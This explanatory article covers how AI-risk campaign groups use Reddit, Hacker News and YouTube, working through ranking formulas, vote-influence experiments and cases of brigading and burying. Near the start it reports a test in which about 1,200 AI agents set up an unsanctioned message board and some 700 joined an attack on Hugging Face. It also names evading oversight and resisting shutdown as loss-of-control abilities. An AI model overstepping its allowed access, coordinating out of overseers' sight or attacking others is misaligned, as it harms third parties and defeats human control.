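# Using Social News Sites and Viral Video to Spread Awareness of AI Risk

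## Who campaigns about AI risk online, and why

AI risk, which many campaigns call existential risk from AI, is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. A handful of non-profit groups run most of the campaigns to persuade people that this could happen. These groups began looking for an audience around 2010 on social news sites, where users vote on what others see, and later added online video.

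### The claim, and how far experts share it

The central claim is that people could lose control of an AI system. Developers train these systems on data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, so they cannot simply specify what a system will aim at. If a system surpassed humans at research and planning, and had aims its makers did not intend, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, calls this "loss of control", meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown as the abilities that would make it possible.

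According to the report, which used evidence published before December 2025, current systems lacked the capabilities for this. *Do not accept*, the website of a campaign from November 2026, leads with a Reuters story from that August. During an OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents (AI programs that pursue tasks on their own) set up a message board, although they should have had no contact with each other or the internet. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators had reconstructed much of the episode by late August, so it was far from a permanent loss of control, but the systems the report assessed are now a year old.

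Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates the probability at 99%, with his fellow researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A mean so far above the median implies that a minority gave very high estimates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. The two findings are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance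 of eventual disaster at 5% and still think the present alarm is overdone.

People who seek out the subject differ from the general public. At the Harvard event behind the 2026 paper, the audience's median estimate was between 40% and 60% before the event began. A campaigner who tests a message on such an audience will learn little about how the public would respond.

### The campaigners

Five organisations recur in the history of these campaigns.

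- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, with the aim of building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. One of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that this was a mistake, and MIRI now wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns for human control of AI, grades AI companies on safety, and funds people who make videos and posts about the subject.
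- 80,000 Hours gives free careers advice to people who want to do good with their work. 80,000 Hours (2026) describes the dangers of advanced AI as the most pressing problem in the world "by a considerable margin".
- ControlAI, a British group with fewer than 15 staff at the time of its last annual report, briefs legislators and seeks a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
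- PauseAI is a volunteer movement that started in 2023 and organises protests and lobbying in more than 15 countries. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* sets out its demand, a global halt to the most advanced AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control.

The groups cooperate. FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with labour unions and religious organisations that do not necessarily share their worst fears. The campaign groups also supply most of the published figures about their own work, often in documents that ask for donations. In the roundup *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) warned that most of the groups listed had written their own entries and that nobody had independently checked the claims.

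### Open votes and private recommendations

On social news sites such as Reddit, Hacker News and the early Digg, users submit links and vote on which ones others see. A formula ranks each post by its votes, its age and any penalties. Anyone can see a post's score, and visitors to the same page see posts in roughly the same order.

Campaigners who post on sites with open voting risk being voted down. In 2010, the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) posted a call for volunteers on LessWrong, a discussion forum it maintained where readers vote on posts. One reader voted the post down for being an ad, adding that they did this even to ads for causes they supported. When someone asked whether they had also voted down an earlier recruiting notice, the reader went back and did so. Because the reader had explained the vote, the campaigners knew the objection and could respond to it.

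Campaigners on social news sites may be tempted by vote brigading, which means organising people to vote on a post they did not come across themselves. Astroturfing, a broader abuse possible on any platform, means presenting paid or centrally organised advocacy as spontaneous.

YouTube and TikTok each use a recommender, software that chooses which videos to show each user, mostly by predicting whether they will click and how long they will watch. Likes and comments may also affect the prediction, and Chana and Floyd asked supporters for both when they launched 80,000 Hours' video channel (*80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, July 2025). But no public tally explains why one video spread and another didn't.

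Many of the early viewers of the same channel's first video came from the 80,000 Hours newsletter, which goes to 500,000 people. The share of people who clicked on the video when YouTube offered it to them then rose over time. *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* (2025) infers that YouTube's recommender had found new viewers who liked the video more than the newsletter's readers did. That may be right, but the video team was testing new titles and thumbnails throughout, which could explain some of the rise.

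On a voting site, campaigners have to please a community that has its own norms and can punish a post that seems like marketing. On a video platform, they have to win over individual viewers, who each decide whether to keep watching. Campaigners therefore often rely on the skills of creators, people who earn an audience, and often a living, by publishing videos or posts online.

When comparing channels, it helps to separate organic reach (views that a platform or its users supply for free) from paid reach (views that a campaign buys through advertising or sponsorship). Because a view may last three seconds or an hour, some campaigners also count viewer minutes, which are views times video length in minutes times the average share watched. A ten-minute video with 1,000 views and an average of 30% watched yields 3,000 viewer minutes.

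### What a campaign is for

Campaigners may want to recruit specialists, raise general awareness, or create political pressure. They often pursue all three aims at once, but each depends on different people.

Campaigns that recruit people to work on AI risk need very few recruits. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the risks of advanced AI, and it assumes that a small number of people in the most important fields contribute a large part of the total impact. It therefore looks for English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, who are unusually able and strongly inclined towards impartial altruism. Viral videos target these people poorly, and *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* concedes that viewers are much less selected for the target audience than readers of the website. The view count is therefore of little use to a recruiter.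 The extra viewers may still be worth having, because each costs almost nothing to reach and some of the right people would never have found a careers site by themselves.

To raise general awareness, campaigners must reach people who start with no knowledge of the subject. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs the research group Palisade, told an audience of creators that the field's jargon means nothing to ordinary people, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. He practised on strangers in bars and airports until he found words that worked. Even professional campaigns can get this wrong. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, complained that MIRI's film for the November 2026 campaign neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would threaten anyone, and so spends its emotional force on persuading people that extinction is bad. Another LessWrong user thought the film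 was fine because many viewers already distrust AI companies.

Awareness alone may not change much, because people can accept a claim but rarely think about it. Opinion researchers use the term "salience" for how high an issue ranks among a person's concerns, whichever side they take. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among potential worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

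To put pressure on legislators, a campaign needs supporters who will act and who live in the right place. A British legislator has little reason to heed a million viewers in Ohio. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and Fournes, illustrates how this pressure works with an imagined member of the European Parliament (MEP) who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing. Acting would use up political capital, and no voter has written to her about it. A better briefing would not change that, but six months of letters from constituents might, because on this account legislators weigh such letters by their number and the commitment behind them, and hardly at all by their prose. The paper also describes a real case, in which the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with PauseAI at a conference in Brussels and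 asked for more public support.

A campaign's aim should also determine its call to action, which is what it asks its audience to do next. A recruiter asks viewers to apply for careers advice, and a political campaigner asks them to write to a representative. After two successful videos, the team behind 80,000 Hours' channel admitted that it wanted viewers to take some action but was not sure which.

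The aims can also conflict. MIRI plans introductory material for policymakers, their advisers and the general public. It also keeps talking to technical experts, partly because only they can hold its arguments to a high standard, and a film made to frighten a cinema audience is unlikely to meet that standard. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* similarly warns that one badly run meeting with a legislator's staff can limit every other group's access.

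### From recruits to elites to everyone

The earliest online outreach was mostly meant to find supporters and recruits, not to persuade the general public. Around 2010 the Singularity Institute asked volunteers to promote its websites and make videos. In a fundraising appeal of December 2012, the Singularity Institute (2012) described its first 12 years as movement-building, meant to create a community of support and a pool of potential researchers. It judged that work sufficient and turned to research. According to one reply to donors beneath the appeal, people who arrived through an interest in rationality tended to be more useful than those who came through an interest in futurism, a difference that would have mattered little to a group seeking mass awareness.

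For roughly the next decade, campaigners focused on elites. MIRI, which took its present name in 2013, worked on research and on outreach to people who might do technical work. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy technology donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into non-profits and grants that urged elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and that this built a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US federal government. Exceptions included FLI's 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, about killer drones.

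The public release of ChatGPT in late 2022 upset this arrangement. In March 2023, *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide stop to large AI training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI shifted its priorities to policy and communications in 2023, and PauseAI began the same year.

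Campaigners turned to mass audiences on a larger scale in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the charity would put its proactive effort into AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The charity launched its video channel in July. In September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. FLI opened a programme to fund creators, and ControlAI began to sponsor established channels. In 2026 the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output during the fellowship concerned AI's effects on society. By November MIRI was planning to show its film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York.

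Campaigners still try to persuade elites as well as the public. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) states that 279 lawmakers had been briefed by March 2026, and it treats public demand as the backing that lets informed governments act.

### The reasons campaigners give

MIRI changed course because it had lost hope that technical research would produce safe methods in time, and because the public had proved more receptive than it expected. Ladish's reason was that research on how AI might evade control had become plentiful, but the field lacked people who could explain it. Miotti spoke of an "awareness gap", and told The Philadelphia Inquirer that creators are a large part of how the public now gets its information. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, saw a political opening, with figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders on the same side. Gates argued that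 the window for slowing AI down is probably short and that grassroots and communications work may be the most underfunded part of the field.

A MIRI colleague who signed as Lisa dissented in a footnote to MIRI's strategy update. She thought research remained the institute's advantage in the medium to long term, and that rigorous technical arguments aimed at government scientists and decision makers in AI companies were needed more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Another worry, raised in the discussion below the update, was that a public campaign built on the message that safe AI is very hard to achieve would lose credibility if the next few years brought apparent progress.

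The campaigners' reasons also do not quite fit together. Miotti writes that awareness barely exists among the public or decision makers. PauseAI holds that most people already want AI slowed down but lack, among other things, a sense of urgency. Both can be true if people dislike the pace of AI for ordinary reasons, such as their jobs, and seldom think about extinction, as the Seismic Foundation's ranking suggests. But the difference affects how a campaign should spend its money. If people have not heard the argument, it should pay to reach more of them. If they have heard it and rank it last, more views may add little, and the money would do more good organising those who already care. PauseAI UK has taken the second course, leaving mass persuasion to other groups. It expects progress in AI itself to be the main source of new members.

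## How voting sites promote or bury a post

Most posts on a voting site get almost no votes, whatever their topic. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, followed 93,019 Reddit posts and found that most finished with a score of 2 or less. A low score for an essay on AI risk is therefore ordinary, and campaigners need more evidence before they blame hostile readers or moderators.

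Reddit and Hacker News both once published the code for their ranking formulas. Both formulas below are historical, because Reddit now keeps its ranking secret and the Hacker News figures come from a 2013 check. They are still useful for planning, since a campaigner can use them to work out how fast a post has to win votes and how little it takes to bury one.

### Reddit's old "hot" formula

Reddit consists of many thousands of communities, called subreddits, each with its own topic. For years the site's default "hot" order gave every post a number. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the number was:

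score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + submission time ÷ 45,000

Submission time here means seconds since a fixed date in December 2005. The logarithm rises by 1 each time the net votes multiply by ten, and the second term rises by 1 for every 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours. A post with 10 net votes therefore tied with a post that had 100 and went up 12.5 hours earlier, and with one that had 1,000 and went up 25 hours earlier. Going from 1 net vote to 10 helped a post as much as going from 10 to 100, so a handful of votes in the first hour could raise a post's rank more than dozens that evening.

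The formula did not include the current time. Miller (2015) explained in *Deriving the Reddit Formula* that a post's score did not shrink as it aged, but newer posts started with higher scores and overtook it. Miller also criticised the formula for using the difference between upvotes and downvotes and ignoring their proportion. A post with 1,000 upvotes and 900 downvotes scored the same as one with 100 upvotes and no downvotes. That would have suited a divisive subject such as AI risk, provided that supporters stayed in the majority.

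The older version of Reddit's code buried a new post unless its early votes were net positive. The listing on the programming site Coderwall multiplies the time term by +1, 0 or −1 for a positive, zero or negative net vote. By late 2013 the time term for a new post was about 5,600, so a new post with one more downvote than upvotes scored about −5,600, and one with equal numbers scored zero. Both ranked below every post in the site's history with a positive net vote. In *Is this voting quirk Reddit's worst flaw or its greatest strength?*, Alfonso reported that two programmers had separately raised this with Reddit and were both told it was intentional. Some users agreed with Reddit, arguing that a busy site receives a lot of rubbish and need not show everyone a post that fails with its first few voters.

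Reddit had changed this by the time Miller wrote. In the later code, a version of which symisc posted in 2017, the sign applies to the votes instead of the time. A post with a net vote of −10 then ranked as if it had been posted 12.5 hours before a neutral one, so it was lowered but not buried.

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, later conceded in Motherboard's *Reddit Admits Its Front Page Is Broken* that users who complained of a stale front page might be right, and the company began work on a new algorithm. Outsiders now have to infer the rules from observation. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2026), Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023. This feed shows all visitors the same trending posts in the same order. They compared posts that were alike in age, rank, title and earlier activity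 but differed in how many comments they had just received. Receiving more than 11 comments in ten minutes raised a post's odds of moving up in the next two minutes by about 11% and cut its odds of moving down by about 12%. Moving up at least one place in turn raised the rate of new comments by 8%.

So attention on r/popular brought more attention, as it did under the old formula, though comments now appeared to count as well as votes. Hostile comments affected rank no differently from other comments. The audit covered only posts that had already reached the top 100, and the data are almost four years old. For a campaigner, the harder step is usually getting a post out of a subreddit's list of new posts.

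### The Hacker News formula

Hacker News, a site for programmers and start-up founders that the investment firm Y Combinator runs, ranks posts on a steeper curve. In *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), Shirriff gave the formula as:

score = (points − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalty

The penalty is 1 for a post in good standing and a fraction for any other. Because age has a larger exponent than points, even the most popular posts eventually fall.

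A post with 10 points after one hour scores 9^0.8 divided by 3^1.8, which is 5.80 divided by 7.22, or about 0.80. A post with 60 points after six hours scores 26.1 divided by 42.2, or about 0.62, so it ranks lower despite having six times the points. If the newer post carries a penalty factor of 0.7, its score drops to 0.56 and it ranks below the older one.

To hold a score of 0.80, the first post would need about 29 points after three hours, 83 after six and 289 after twelve. Few posts gain points that quickly. Shirriff found that articles tended to get many of their votes in the first hour or two, and that voting then slowed just as the formula began to penalize them for their age.

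Shirriff checked the formula by collecting the top 60 stories every minute for several days and calculating what each should have scored. Most stories ranked where the formula predicted. The exceptions consistently ranked lower, which suggests hidden penalties rather than an error in the formula. On average, about 20% of front-page stories and 38% of second-page stories had a penalty. Shirriff's earlier *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) compared the code published by then with an older version, which had an age exponent of 1.4 and no penalties. It also warned that the live site might not match the published code. The 2013 figures, too, may no longer match the live site.

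### Early votes, luck and quality

Under either formula, an early vote moves a post up, so more people see it. Researchers have tested whether votes also attract more votes, regardless of the quality of what people are voting on.

The clearest evidence that luck matters comes from an experiment with music. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), let 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some chose without knowing what others had chosen. The rest were split at random into eight "worlds" and could see how often people in their own world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting from zero. The experimenters used the first group's choices to measure a song's quality, and compared the eight worlds to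 see how often the same song would succeed if the process were repeated.

The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Showing download counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict. Both effects grew in a second experiment that listed songs in order of popularity, as a voting site does. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts reversed the true popularity ranking and found that for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

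Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested this on a working social news site, which they could not name for legal reasons. Over five months they randomly altered the ratings of some of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. A false upvote made a further upvote 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. A false downvote had no lasting effect on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explained that some users corrected the unfair rating while others added downvotes, and that the two roughly cancelled out. The site listed comments by time, not votes, so the extra upvote did not make a comment more prominent, and much of its effect must have come from people seeing that someone else had approved.

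On Reddit, a vote changes a post's visible score and its position. Between September 2013 and January 2014, Glenski and Weninger ran a program that picked Reddit's newest post every two minutes and randomly assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The program cast the vote after a delay of up to an hour and recorded the score four days later. One upvote raised the final score by 11% on average, and one downvote lowered it by 5%. The upvoted posts were also 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, roughly the level of a front-page hit.

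That last figure is a small increase in absolute terms. If one post in a thousand would have reached 2,000 anyway, the extra vote would add one more in every four thousand. Most posts stayed at the bottom with or without the extra vote. The timing of the vote also mattered less than Reddit folklore suggests, since a vote cast an hour after submission helped a post nearly as much as an immediate one.

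The flaw in Reddit's old code was live during the experiment, yet the results suggest that a single early downvote did not usually doom a post, contrary to what some users believed. The 30,796 posts that received a random downvote scored about 5% lower on average, and they were no less likely to reach the highest scores, probably because other voters soon brought most of the good posts back above zero. The flaw could still have done serious damage in small subreddits with few other voters, or where several people voted a post down together.

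The results for comments were the opposite. A random downvote cut a comment's final score by 37%, while an upvote had no clear effect on the average. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so one downvote in a crowded thread may hide a comment. A few hostile voters can therefore do more harm to campaigners who answer critics under other people's posts than to those who submit their own posts.

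Together, the experiments suggest that quality sets broad limits on how well a post can do, and that luck decides much of the outcome within those limits. An excellent essay may fail one day and succeed on another, so a single result is weak evidence about the message. To compare two ways of explaining AI risk, a campaign would need to post many examples of each or test them somewhere other than a voting site.

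These effects are probably different in size on voting sites today. Music fans choosing among 48 songs had little else to look at, and Reddit has replaced the ranking that Glenski and Weninger studied. The general pattern is more likely to hold, since Chan and colleagues found a similar feedback loop on r/popular a decade later. It may be stronger on small sites, where a post needs fewer votes to reach the front page. Raykar (2026) analysed the small computing forum Lobsters and concluded that early upvotes "can easily boost a post to the front page".

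### How a post gets buried

Downvotes are the simplest way to bury a post, and anyone with a Reddit account can cast them. Alfonso reports that a founder of the picture site Quickmeme allegedly used automated accounts for months to vote up links to his own site and vote down competitors' links, which then effectively disappeared. Moderators of the subreddit r/AdviceAnimals investigated, and Reddit banned links to Quickmeme from the entire site.

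Moderators can also remove a post, no matter how many votes it has. Hacker News's published code had an equivalent, a "bury" mark that multiplied a post's score by 0.001. A marked post would need thousands of times as many votes to offset the penalty.

Hacker News readers cannot vote a submission down, but they can flag it. In 2014 a blogger argued that the site's algorithm penalised stories about social issues. A member of the site's staff replied on Hacker News (2014) that the algorithm took no account of social issues, apart from a few temporary measures to stop one big story from filling the page. Most of the effect, the staff member said, came from users' flags and from software that detects voting rings, which are groups who vote for one another's posts. If that is right, a subject can do badly on Hacker News because enough readers are tired of it, even if the site has no policy against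 it. Appealing to the staff would not help campaigners in that case, because it would not change how readers feel about the subject.

Other penalties are automatic. Shirriff found that links to certain popular websites started with a factor between 0.25 and 0.8. YouTube was one of them, so in 2013 a campaigner who submitted a YouTube video started at a disadvantage to one who submitted an essay from an obscure blog. One theory was that the penalty corrects for the extra votes popular links get because several people tend to submit them at once.

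The penalty for heated threads is the one most likely to affect a post about human extinction. In the published code, it applied to any post with more than 20 comments and more comments than points, and it multiplied the score by (points ÷ comments)². A post with 100 points and 125 comments would keep 64% of its score. On the live site, Shirriff found that the penalty began at 40 comments and seemed harsher, perhaps cubing the ratio instead of squaring it, which would leave the same post with 51%. The penalty took effect at once, dropping one article from fifth place to 22nd when it received its 40th comment and another out of the top 60.

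The rule exists because long quarrels crowd out the discussions the site is meant for. Fisher (2019), in *How Hacker News stays interesting*, described a thread that filled with amateur psychoanalysis, arguments about religion and mean remarks about the writer. The site removed the post from its front page, which Fisher thought was right. Campaign supporters who rush to answer every critic in a thread with more comments than points may accidentally trigger the penalty and push the post off the front page, although the same burst of comments would have helped it on r/popular.

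Early votes from friends may also get a post penalized. Minutes after Shirriff's own article reached the front page, it received a penalty of 0.2 and dropped off. Without the penalty, it would have been fifth. Shirriff later heard that the voting-ring detector had gone off by mistake. A reader whose popular posts all had the same trouble suspected that early votes from many friends were enough to set it off. Shirriff's article still got about 25,000 page views, so a post may already have reached most of its readers by the time it drops off the front page.

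The best-documented case of organised burying comes from Digg, once one of the world's most popular sites, with about 30 million visitors a month. Users could "digg" a link to promote it or "bury" it to demote it. In May 2009 a group of conservative users set up a private mailing list, the Digg Patriots, to make the site less liberal. For *Bury Until They Change Their Ways*, Peterson read nearly 13,000 of the group's emails, which covered 11 months and leaked in August 2010. The emails contained almost 7,000 links. Members urged one another to bury links they considered liberal and promoted one another's submissions. Because comments helped a link rise, the group told members not to argue under posts they were trying to bury.

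The emails prove the group's intention and the scale of its effort better than they prove its success. AlterNet, the progressive outlet that exposed the group, said the group had about 100 members and claimed it could bury more than 90% of the articles from certain users and websites within one to three hours, according to MediaPost's *Are Digg Patriots a Harbinger of What's to Come?* The 90% figure comes from the group's political opponents, and a link on Digg could also fail because too few people voted for it.

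Some members had doubts about organising by email. They defended it by saying that liberals outnumbered them, so uncoordinated voting would always bury conservative views. Peterson conceded that, from their side, the campaign resembled a get-out-the-vote drive. But other users did not know about the campaign and had no chance to respond, and sites generally treat vote brigading as cheating whatever the cause. Slashdot's *Buried By The Brigade At Digg* reported that Digg's next version would replace the "bury" button with one for reporting abuse, and found it plausible that dishonest promotion does less harm than dishonest burying.

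### Telling a penalty from a lack of votes

On Hacker News, anyone can roughly check for a hidden penalty by calculating a post's score from its points and age and comparing it with the scores of its neighbours. If the post ranks where its score would put it, there is no sign of a penalty. In Shirriff's example from November 2013, a story about a *New York Times* editorial had a raw score of 1.65 but ranked between stories with scores of 1.41 and 0.79, so a penalty must have multiplied its score by a factor between about 0.47 and 0.85.

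The check can reveal a penalty, but not whether it came from readers' flags, an automatic rule or a moderator's decision. It also needs a record of ranks and points while the post is live, because final totals do not show the order of events. Quality News' *Towards a fairer ranking formula for Hacker News* describes a free tool that collects this data minute by minute and charts each story's history. A campaign should look at such a chart before complaining about its treatment.

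### AI risk on Hacker News

In October 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published an essay against what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would almost certainly destroy humanity. The Hacker News thread *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) ended with 36 points and 16 comments. The modest number of votes is enough to explain the post's fall, since even if all 36 points had arrived at once, its ranking score would have dropped to 0.41 after six hours. The heated-thread penalty could not have applied, because 16 comments were too few under either version of the rule and well below the final number of points.

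The discussion was small but thoughtful. One reader doubted that an AI could improve itself quickly, because designing things is hard. Another answered that even a low probability of destroying humanity was worth reducing. A third wondered whether the Singularity Institute might grow into an enemy of AI research. Someone also linked to a thread on LessWrong, where the same essay already had 66 comments. At the time, the people most willing to argue about AI risk were on LessWrong, which the institute maintained, and Hacker News added a few dozen votes from outside.

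The following year, the LessWrong essay *So You Want to Save the World* (2011) did better on Hacker News, with 112 points and 40 comments. In 2013 the penalty began at 40 comments, but this thread would have avoided it because it had almost three times as many points as comments. The title did not mention AI, and an early commenter took it as a prompt to talk about curing ageing. A title that leaves out the subject may attract more clicks, but some of the readers it brings will want to discuss something else.

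*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years and may go on to exterminate them. Its Hacker News thread of 3 April 2025, also titled *AI 2027*, had 949 points and 621 comments, with 26 times as many points as the "Scary Idea" thread. Better campaigning explains little of that increase. ChatGPT had appeared in between, and many of the site's readers now used AI at work every day. The thread also had more comments per point than the two earlier threads, though still well below the level that brings a penalty. We can't tell from the totals whether comments outnumbered points for a while earlier in the day.

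The thread was large but unfriendly. One reader gave up partway through and called the scenario mostly fantasy, and another found it hostile to China. Programmers on Hacker News objected that the AI systems they used still wrote code that took longer to fix than to write by hand. Some thought the people who control AI were a more plausible danger than AI itself. Others defended the scenario and accused the site's users of denial, pointing out that heads of AI companies had given similar warnings for years. One reader asked what anyone was supposed to do if they believed all of it. A suggestion to organise politically drew doubts that this would delay matters by more than a few months. This exchange is probably more informative than the 949 points for a campaign that wants its audience to take a next step.

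A second Hacker News discussion the following month was partly about the date in the title. One reader had found that the main author's median estimate had already moved to 2028, that the other authors expected the events later still, and that they had kept 2027 partly because changing it would be annoying. The reader thought this showed how seriously to take the exercise. Others replied that a few years' difference hardly mattered if the outcome was extinction. The precise date probably helped the scenario spread, but it also gave critics an easy target.

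In June 2025 someone submitted a follow-up, *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, to Hacker News. After six hours the post had 36 points, which gives it a score of 0.41 on the 2013 formula. An hour-old post with only five points would score 0.42 and rank above it. Fewer people wanted to read the follow-up, a long analysis of a critique of a forecast, but that doesn't mean the site had turned against the subject.

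## Asking supporters to vote, rate and post

A group with a few hundred committed supporters can ask them to vote, comment or buy in the first hours or days, when it helps most. Groups worried about AI have made such requests since 2010. They have mostly asked for work, money, shares and reviews, and have seldom openly asked for votes on a social news site.

### The Singularity Institute's volunteers

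In July 2010 the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) addressed its call for volunteers partly to students who wanted to give money but had none. It suggested that volunteers promote its websites, make videos, translate its pages, host LessWrong meetups and hold monthly dinner parties to win new supporters. Volunteers needed basic English and had to meet deadlines with little supervision. The call did not mention voting or give a target for the number of recruits.

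That December, Kaj Sotala, who had been a visiting fellow at the Institute earlier in the year, reposted its fundraising appeal on LessWrong as *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* and added his own line asking readers on Facebook to "like" the appeal's page. Someone also promoted the appeal on Reddit. The fundraiser reached its target, and MIRI (2011) then encouraged supporters to join its Facebook group and to introduce the Institute to people they knew. There seems to be no record of how many people liked the page, so we can't tell whether the likes brought in any money.

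The LessWrong thread also showed how easily votes can come to measure gratitude and humour more than the quality of comments. Readers upvoted people who announced a donation. One reader noticed that a £300 gift had earned 14 points, or about $32 a point, while a $100 gift announced with a joke had earned 15. At $32 a point, a donor who reported a cheque for $13,200 should have had more than 400 points, but had five when another reader checked. Nobody had organised this voting, and it did no harm.

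The Institute also appealed for money through Philanthroper, a site that featured small charities and asked visitors for $1 each. A group of donors matched the day's gifts. The technology blog Gizmodo had already covered the fundraiser, and the Institute asked supporters to submit it to other news sites. Donors needed a US bank account, which ruled out many of LessWrong's foreign readers. The Institute named no target beyond a "healthy total", and there seems to be no published figure for the amount raised.

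By 2011 the Institute had a website for volunteers, and some of the tasks on it made LessWrong readers uneasy. One was search engine optimisation (making a site rank higher in search results), which a reader compared to a Nigerian scam. Others replied that it could be as innocent as adding useful references to Wikipedia or asking real fans to link to a site, and that nobody respectable posted links at random. The site also had a mailing list for "flash mobs". Another reader warned that anyone who stumbled on the list could allege a conspiracy, which might discredit Institute work that had become popular on its own. The reader advised giving out the details only to people who emailed first. This would have made the list harder to find but more damaging if it leaked.

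Getting volunteers to do anything was a more basic problem. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher the Institute had just hired, at first asked volunteers to contact him so he could assign them tasks. He gave this up in 2011 because it took too much time. In his experience, the odds that a volunteer would do a task they had agreed to were "very low". He published his list of tasks instead and hoped people would pick some for themselves. Working alone and in one sitting, a reader soon found him a free tool for backing up documents.

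Muehlhauser gave no completion rate, and his tasks included research and graphic design, which are much harder than clicking a link. His remark still suggests that a campaign should count completed actions, not promises. The Institute later tried to do this. MIRI's *Call for help* asked for proofreaders through an online system that recorded volunteers' hours and awarded them points.

### Charity contests decided by votes

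Some companies have let the public vote on which charities receive their money. JPMorgan Chase ran one of the largest of these contests, Chase Community Giving, on Facebook. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facebook Votes Sought in Giveaway* (2009), it offered $5 million to charities with budgets of $10 million or less. The 100 charities with the most votes would each receive $25,000 and could then compete for a larger prize.

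Groups that fund research into ageing, which shared some supporters with the Singularity Institute, organised voting in the contest. Each Facebook user had 20 votes. Volunteers at the Immortality Institute, a life-extension group, listed 24 charities in order of importance, so that people who tired of voting would at least support the top four. Fight Aging!'s *Vote For Longevity Science in the Chase Community Giving Initiative* reprinted the list and urged readers to recruit their friends. It described the campaign as useful practice as well as a way to raise money, because a community's social networks, like a muscle, weaken without use. When Chase offered grants of $10,000 in a later round, the same blog's *Vote for SENS Foundation at Chase Community Giving* (2012) said that the cause had enough supporters to win any such contest.

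There is no sign that the Singularity Institute took part. It was not among the 24 charities on the list, and its news posts from 2010 and 2011 announced several fundraisers but never mentioned Chase. The contest's categories, such as health care, housing and hunger, were also a poor fit, although it might have entered under education. This does not prove that it stayed out, since a supporter could have asked for votes somewhere that left no record.

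The sponsors of these contests expected each charity to bring its own supporters, so asking for votes was not brigading. Reddit held a similar vote when it let users choose which non-profits would share 10% of its 2014 advertising revenue, and a LessWrong user posted a link for voting for MIRI. The results showed which charities could mobilise people but were little guide to which did the most good. Sponsors could also overrule the voters. Fight Aging! complained that the organisers of an American Express contest had vetoed longevity research regardless of the vote.

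### Likes and weekly tasks

80,000 Hours has continued to ask supporters to help its video channel, AI in Context. In early 2026 it released a video about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can, 80,000 Hours asked readers to share the video with people who should see it, to like it and to leave a comment, "even a short one". It said this would help get YouTube to recommend the video. The post also asked what had and hadn't worked in the video.

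These two requests draw different kinds of comments. A short comment left to help the video get recommended gives the makers almost no feedback. Readers who answered the second request wrote that the video might be too technical for a general audience and that it never made clear why the AI in its story acted as it did.

80,000 Hours has not published how many supporters responded. By then the channel's first video had passed 10 million views and its second had passed 3 million. A thousand likes from supporters would equal one for every 10,000 views of the first video, so they could matter only if they came early and influenced YouTube's later recommendations. They might not help, because the charity's newsletter readers had apparently liked the first video less than the viewers YouTube found later did.

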